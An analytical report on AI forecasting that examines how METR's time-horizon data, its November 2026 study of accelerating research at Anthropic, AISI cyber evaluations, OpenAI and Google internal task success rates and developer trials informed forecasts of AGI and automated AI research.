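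Panellists who start from the same baseline and assume the same slow growth rate will err in the same direction, which is probably what happened here. Adding more panellists would not have helped much.

### Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts

Individual forecasters describe their reasoning in more detail, which makes it easier to see how one measurement can move several of them.

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that METR's longest reported 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to measure accurately, probably around 40 hours or more. She started from METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because the recent trend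 might be faster. She predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index in much the same way, using the best score of 154 and its growth of 15.5 points a year to forecast 169.

Seven weeks later she gave up the first of these forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. She had already joined METR when she wrote this.

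She looked at the individual tasks instead of taking the 12 hours literally, because METR's interval was so wide. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She also considered work outside METR's suite. AI agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, which would take a person weeks or months.

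Cotra also had a more theoretical reason to expect fast growth. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but a year-long software project nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size by dividing them up and keeping good records. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, human working time becomes a poor measure of difficulty at about the length of METR's new tasks. A colleague suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take.

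Although she had more than quadrupled her forecast for METR's measure, her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 hardly changed. It was 10% in January, which other forecasters told her was a bit high, but in March 10% seemed about right to her again.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same series in August 2025 and became less confident that full automation would come soon. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the horizons METR measured had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term. Progress had sped up, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he had thought eight hours possible by then. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start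 of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes, they would double about five times by the start of 2028 and reach two working weeks, the figure he published. At the same rate, they would reach 11 hours in September 2026. METR reportedly measured a horizon of about a working week for models of that time, more than three times as long.

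He had reversed his position well before then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the probability for the end of 2028, effectively the same date, from 15% to just under 30%. Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 had exceeded his expectations. But he relied heavily on his own trials. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made only a few days' progress, or perhaps slightly more than a week's, largely because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

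He estimated from such results that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. This evidence is partly independent of METR's, because an error in METR's human timings would not have changed what the agents built.

Opus 4.6 contributed to all these revisions. It led Cotra to raise her forecast for METR's horizon, helped change Greenblatt's mind, and was one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines in April. Three groups of forecasters moved in the same direction within a few months, but this is weaker evidence than three independent revisions would be, because one model prompted much of the movement and its measured horizon was among the least certain METR had published. Greenblatt called the measurement unreliable.

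### Forecasters who see the same data and still disagree

None of this has produced agreement about AGI. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

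The median expert thought this 80% likely and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Simply combining the experts' medians gives a 50% chance that it happens by around 2057, later than 2050 because of the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave medians in August for the Automated Coder that ranged from late 2027 to early 2030. A company might automate its coding long before AI can do every office job, but that difference between the milestones is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 years or more on its own.

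Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project have moved their forecasts in opposite directions. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" moved later. Over roughly the same months, the AI Futures Project moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, and by August it had moved them slightly earlier again, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR's new measurements were public, so Metaculus users either gave them little weight or didn't think that progress on longer software tasks brought this milestone closer.

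An older experiment separates disagreement about data from disagreement about what the data mean. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts predicted, among other things, several inputs to Epoch's Direct Approach, a model that predicts transformative AI from training compute. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's results using their answers.

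| Source of the inputs | Model's median date | Model's probability by 2070 | Same group's direct answer for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 2036 | 76% | Not applicable |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

The model was the same in every row, so the inputs alone moved its median by 29 years. With the superforecasters' own inputs, Epoch's model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070, but when asked directly, they said 3.75%. They evidently did not believe that enough compute would lead to transformative AI in the way the model assumes, so an error in Epoch's data would have made little difference to their forecast.

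People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they imply. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ importantly in how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards human-level AI, and another year of accurate scores won't resolve that disagreement.

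METR (2025) came to a similar view when it ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters about the effects of hypothetical changes in the pace of AI research. It observed that "significant disagreement remains in interpreting the implications of these measurements". Across all the questions the institute's panel had answered by late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty.

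METR's and Epoch's data therefore closely constrain forecasts on questions such as what the best time horizon will be in eight months, where the same organisation supplies both the starting value and the answer. Errors in these forecasts are probably highly correlated. For AGI, the data are compatible with median dates from the late 2020s to the 2050s. A mistake in METR's task lengths would shift many of those dates by months, while disagreements about what can be inferred from the tasks account for differences of decades.

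## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and the forecasts that followed it

In November 2026, several forecasters changed their forecasts by years within a week because of a single report. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030.

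### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

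The team wanted to know whether progress inside the company had sped up, how much of any speed-up AI had caused, and whether a bottleneck would soon end it. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how training methods had improved, internal surveys, and even data crediting progress to particular employees. The team also interviewed about 15 key staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of this material. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

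Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, that Anthropic withheld a few items, and that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published version, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

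### The doubled pace

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so they rose roughly as much in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall conclusion is less precise. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project agreed, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

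METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons why the all-developer figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its own series is probably the better guide to its progress.

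METR's figure of 1.9 also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

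Mowshowitz thinks the internal models settle the important question of whether Anthropic's progress has lastingly sped up. With only the public models, he writes, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. A jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same average rise. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 13, that year's rise is 28 points, about 1.9 times the usual, but the next year's may well be 15 again. If the pace itself has nearly doubled, the next year should bring at least another 28. The internal models kept improving quickly after Mythos, which suggests a lasting acceleration, but a few models over a few months are weak evidence of a trend.

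### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but steady growth can't explain a change of pace. If capability rises by the same amount with every fivefold increase in compute, fivefold growth each year produces steady progress. Compute alone could double that pace only by growing 25-fold a year.

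That answers only part of the objection. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, given them more compute for experiments or bought better data. METR saw the headcount figures, but readers can't tell how it weighed them. METR also warns that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company equally.

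If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, rising with the square root of each, employees who were 12 times as productive would speed it up about 3.5-fold. That exceeds even the 3-fold speed-up that would not surprise METR, so either the employees overestimate their gains or progress depends less on labour than this calculation assumes.

METR already distrusted such surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

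METR lists reasons its estimate of the pace could be too high or too low. The AECI focuses on tasks with easily verified answers, which may exaggerate progress. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

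Forecasters also need to know whether the faster pace will last. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### From METR's estimate to a SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues were most interested in the part of the acceleration caused by AI, because it can lead to further acceleration. They estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's numbers give the same result. An acceleration of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the historical rate, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate.

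The result is sensitive to both numbers, so the table repeats the calculation for other values that METR considers possible, and for the case where AI caused only half of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if it caused 50% | Due to AI, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR would not be surprised) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
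| 3 (METR would not be surprised) | 2 | 2.6 |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The estimates in the table's first two rows are within or just above that range, so someone who trusted the figure for all developers more than the one for Anthropic would have had little reason to change a forecast like Greenblatt's.

If the 1.7 figure is right, the effect is large. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the square-root example, that speedup would require employees to be about 2.9 times as productive. They calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

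In August the AI Futures Project had reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, its model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group kept the model but looked only at the simulated futures that matched its reading of METR's report. In these futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because those futures had slower growth.

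Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact, although it is a guess multiplied by an uncertain measurement. A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so METR's report would raise it to 50% only if the report were 24 times as likely if AI was speeding up progress that much as if it wasn't. A factor of six would raise it only to 20%. METR's wide range makes a factor of 24 hard to justify from the public evidence alone. Forecasters who already doubted the model would start from a higher probability and need less evidence, but they would also have less reason to trust its filtered dates. The group looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a strong conclusion.

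It also used five simpler methods. One extrapolates the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Another is a small model by Tom Davidson, who also built the Full Takeoff Model.

| Method | Date of the SAR | Main input or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | The 1.7 speed-up from METR's report |
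| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI growth and an assumption about earlier uplift |
| Automation of research tasks | Late 2027 | Anthropic's data on its own work |
| Davidson's model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone can keep accelerating progress |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Workers' own estimates |

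These dates are close together, but the methods overlap. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The group used the filtered model to judge which settings for the research-taste method were plausible. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software improvements can drive an accelerating cycle without more hardware, which is a major point of disagreement.

The automation method is more plausibly independent, since it uses the share of research tasks that AI does instead of benchmark scores. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The labour method uses the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts, and the group says they may be too optimistic. The method still gives the latest of the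 six dates, partly because it leaves out the effect of automation on progress and assumes exponential growth, which the group suspects is too slow.

Every forecaster in the group thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that many things had influenced them, but that "the single biggest source was the METR report". They also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

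### Other reactions

Several people drew similar conclusions from the same material. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. He noted that this agreed with other methods. Since the AI Futures Project also extrapolated Anthropic's automation levels, comparing the two calculations can reveal arithmetic errors but doesn't provide separate evidence about AI.

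Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She based this on METR's report and the text of the policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford emphasised that the acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. Both were interpreting METR's findings, and neither claimed to have new measurements.

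Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly. In a second post on thezvi, he told forecasters, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for some time, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. He put the probability of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If developers did nothing to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

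His criticism is partly right. Anyone who had accepted Anthropic's figures of 1.5 and 1.7 should have found 1.9 unremarkable. Greenblatt had also found reasons to shorten his timelines in the spring, when Redwood Research published his post on large software projects. But before November, most of these claims came from companies describing their own work. An assessment by a careful outside group that has seen the internal data adds evidence, especially since METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power made one unlikely.

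That extra credibility shouldn't count as another measurement, because METR's report used the same index as the document for Haiku 5.5, with newer models added. A forecaster who had already used the earlier figure should adjust for the new models and for METR's scrutiny, but shouldn't multiply the odds again as if METR had discovered the acceleration independently.

### The redacted evidence

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase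 the risks METR worries about.

The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but less convincing for summary figures, as an earlier report shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

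METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

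Readers might infer from that example that the evidence hidden in November is also stronger than the published evidence, and Mowshowitz reads METR as implying this. But METR also writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence would raise or lower the estimate for someone less convinced than METR. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

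Anthropic's interests don't settle the matter either. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of runaway progress could bring regulation. METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic chose which data to give METR and which to let the public see.

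### What the agreement is worth

By mid-November, the forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members, the results of their six methods, and Todd's extrapolation pointed to 2027. Most of these forecasts depended at least partly on METR's report or Anthropic's data. If AECI exaggerates Anthropic's recent progress, METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, and so is the speed-up of 1.7. The AI Futures Project's forecasters will then all tend to expect a SAR too early.

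If the errors of four such forecasts had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the four together would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a high one is plausible because the forecasters name the same main source. They also all assume that faster progress on well-specified tasks will soon produce AI able to choose good research directions, which METR's data can't test. AI models did poorly on METR's judgement tasks later in November, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

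The agreement still reflects some independent evidence. Benchmark scores could have risen without much change in Anthropic's ratings of automation or its employees' reports, but both changed too. METR's researchers saw more evidence than anyone else outside the company, and most came to believe in an acceleration they had not expected. This makes it fairly likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The size of AI's contribution is much less certain, and the date of a SAR depends heavily on it.

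Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis within weeks. If it finds the same acceleration in the same scores, that will mainly confirm METR's calculations. Outside tests of Models 2, 3 and 4 after their release would be a better check on the scores. A similar study at another developer would show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic.

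## Measurements that do not come from METR or Epoch AI

If AI is improving as fast as METR's chart shows, people who use other tasks and time other workers should find a similar rate of improvement. AISI tests models on its own cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work their staff give them. Randomised trials have measured whether programmers finish sooner when they can use AI. Each of these checks a different part of METR's work, and none repeats it exactly.

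### AISI's cyber tasks

AISI's measurements are the most similar to METR's. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates 80% time horizons and their doubling time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, a figure that also appears in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend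 predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

One reason is that the test was nearly too easy for these two models. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI could calculate a horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because the models succeed too often without the limit. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

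AISI also runs a test that depends less on human timings. It counts how many steps of a long attack a model completes on each of two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish the attack on the other network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The networks are small and undefended, and two are too few to establish a trend, but the results make it less likely that the long cyber horizons come only from how AISI timed its tasks.

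AISI used METR's time-horizon method with different tasks and human times. If METR's trend were steep only because METR picked unusual tasks or timed unusual people, AISI should not have found a similar trend. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is therefore the best separate evidence for the doubling time of about four months that several forecasters use.

AISI's measurements are a better check on METR's data than on its method, because both organisations measure difficulty in human working time and use self-contained tasks. Both also rely mainly on estimates for the longest tasks, and AISI has only a few measured times for its six longest. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, both trends will be too steep.

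### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The companies' figures come from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the tasks its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose over the period, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

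OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the agents look better than they are. For example, if agents succeed at 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome, their measured success rate is 46%. If they also failed another 25 tasks with unclear outcomes, their true rate across all 125 is 37%.

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Its headline figures count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains. METR's logistic formula can convert these success rates into rough time horizons if we assume that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each group's lower and upper limits).

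| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, calculated from these rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, calculated from these rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculated 80% horizons are much less reliable than the success rates, because they lie far below the task lengths that the rates cover.

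Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. A Russian news article about the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models.

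This variation makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September that staff were handing over more kinds of work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds with the highest success rates in November. If half of tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run models, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three quarters were monitoring and the rest were writing that code, agents would succeed 66% of the time without having improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain.

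According to Naam, Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows a level and not a growth rate. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Google was automating some parts of the process, but people remained involved.

Like METR, the companies sort tasks by how long they take a person, but almost everything else is different. The tasks come from employees, and at OpenAI an AI estimates their lengths and judges the results. How success is judged can make a large difference. METR's *Notes* includes a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 80% on such a test might therefore produce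 acceptable work only 40% of the time.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam compares the two kinds of data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converts ECI scores instead, he gets 80% horizons of about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. By his estimate, the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

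Some of the gap in level comes from requests that no agent could have satisfied. Employees sometimes make ambiguous or impossible requests, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on shorter tasks. On the October curve calculated above, this would cut the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 6. The 50% horizon would fall proportionally much less, from 133 minutes to 95.

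Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. He doesn't seem to have adjusted Google's figure, so the real difference between the two companies may be smaller than it looks. In his January note for METR, Kwa gave an extreme example of the same problem. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

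The human times also come from different kinds of people. METR's testers were skilled professionals who didn't know the code they were working on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, points out that someone who knew the codebase might have been faster. An OpenAI researcher who delegates a task usually knows the system well, so a job that would take one of METR's testers five hours might count as half an hour at OpenAI.

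Naam accepts that experts could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Kwa also expects top engineers to be faster, but gives no number. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap falls from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to 4.1-fold at Google. But OpenAI defines a task's length only as the time a person would take. If its classifier estimates the time for someone new to the code, the gap shrinks little.

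The six- and nine-hour figures are also uncertain, because they depend on METR's 80% horizons, which could be up to twice as long under another reasonable curve. The choice of curve still can't explain a 33-fold gap. Agents are very probably less reliable at ordinary research work than a literal reading of the benchmarks suggests, though perhaps by a factor closer to three than to thirty.

### A lower level or slower growth

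Forecasters need to know whether AI performance on real work merely lags behind benchmark performance or is also improving more slowly. The table shows when an 80% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours), counting from October 2026.

| 80% horizon in October 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours (converted from ECI scores) | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
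| 16 minutes (Naam's figure for OpenAI) | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |

At the same growth rate of one doubling every four months, the lower starting point delays the date by about 20 months. If performance on real work also improves only half as fast, the delay is nearly five years.

A lower starting horizon may not require a later forecast. The AI 2027 forecasters set their thresholds in METR's units, and Naam acknowledges that they knew real tasks might be quite different. A forecaster who chose a threshold of many years because benchmark tasks are easier than real ones would count that difference twice by also lowering the starting horizon. Slower growth in the horizon would affect the forecast whatever the threshold.

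METR's original paper gives one reason to expect similar growth. It lists 16 features that make a task "messy", such as irreversible mistakes and success that is hard to measure. According to the review, AI did worse on messy tasks but improved on them about as fast as on neat ones. If benchmarks differ from real work mostly in messiness, the gap in AI performance between them should stay roughly constant. However, this evidence comes from METR itself and from tasks that METR could grade.

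OpenAI's figures are more independent. Its agents succeeded at 23% of tasks of two to four hours in March and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. The calculated 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, or one doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. The calculated 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, a rate of one doubling every 19 months.

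So the answer depends strongly on the success rate, and Naam's choice of 80% gives the more pessimistic answer. That choice is reasonable for deciding what people can safely hand over without checking, but growth at that level is hard to measure over a few months. METR's trend would have predicted about one doubling between June and October. On the October curve, a doubling of the 80% horizon would raise success on 16-minute tasks only from 80% to 86%. A small change in the kinds of tasks people delegate, or in how the classifier labels them, could easily hide that increase.

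Changes in delegation could also make agents appear to get worse. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff give them nine routine tasks for every hard one. Their overall success rate is 74%. Later, agents succeed at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and staff trust them enough that half the tasks they assign are hard. The overall rate falls to 65%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task. OpenAI observed in September that staff were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, so its data may include some of this effect, as well as the opposite effect from easier monitoring work.

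AISI's cyber results support fast growth most clearly. OpenAI's data support it at a success rate of about 50% and contradict it at 80%, but they cover too short a period, and the mix of tasks changes too much, to settle the question. Google's chart can't show growth. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's version. That also fits the trend, but it isn't a separate kind of measurement because it uses Epoch's method.

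### Controlled trials of AI's effect on developers

A controlled trial measures whether AI helps people finish their work sooner, without assuming that a task's length shows how hard it is for AI. The best-known trial comes from METR, but it uses different tasks and human timings from METR's chart. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

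The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. We can infer little from the trial about programmers in general, because it included only 16 people, all working on code they knew very well. But it is strong evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

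The slowdown is consistent with METR's chart, on which the best models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. Kwa explains that converting a horizon into a speed-up also requires knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and the AI succeeds half the time. If each attempt takes the developer 10 minutes, and the developer does the task by hand when the AI fails, the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, so the developer works 1.5 times as fast. If each attempt takes 35 minutes, the average at the same success rate is 65 minutes, so the AI slows the developer down.

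A single trial can't show how fast AI is improving. METR's later study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which suggests that the effect had become positive by early 2026, but a growth rate calculated from the two results would be unreliable because of the later study's recruitment problem. Neither study tested the models behind the forecasts of November 2026.

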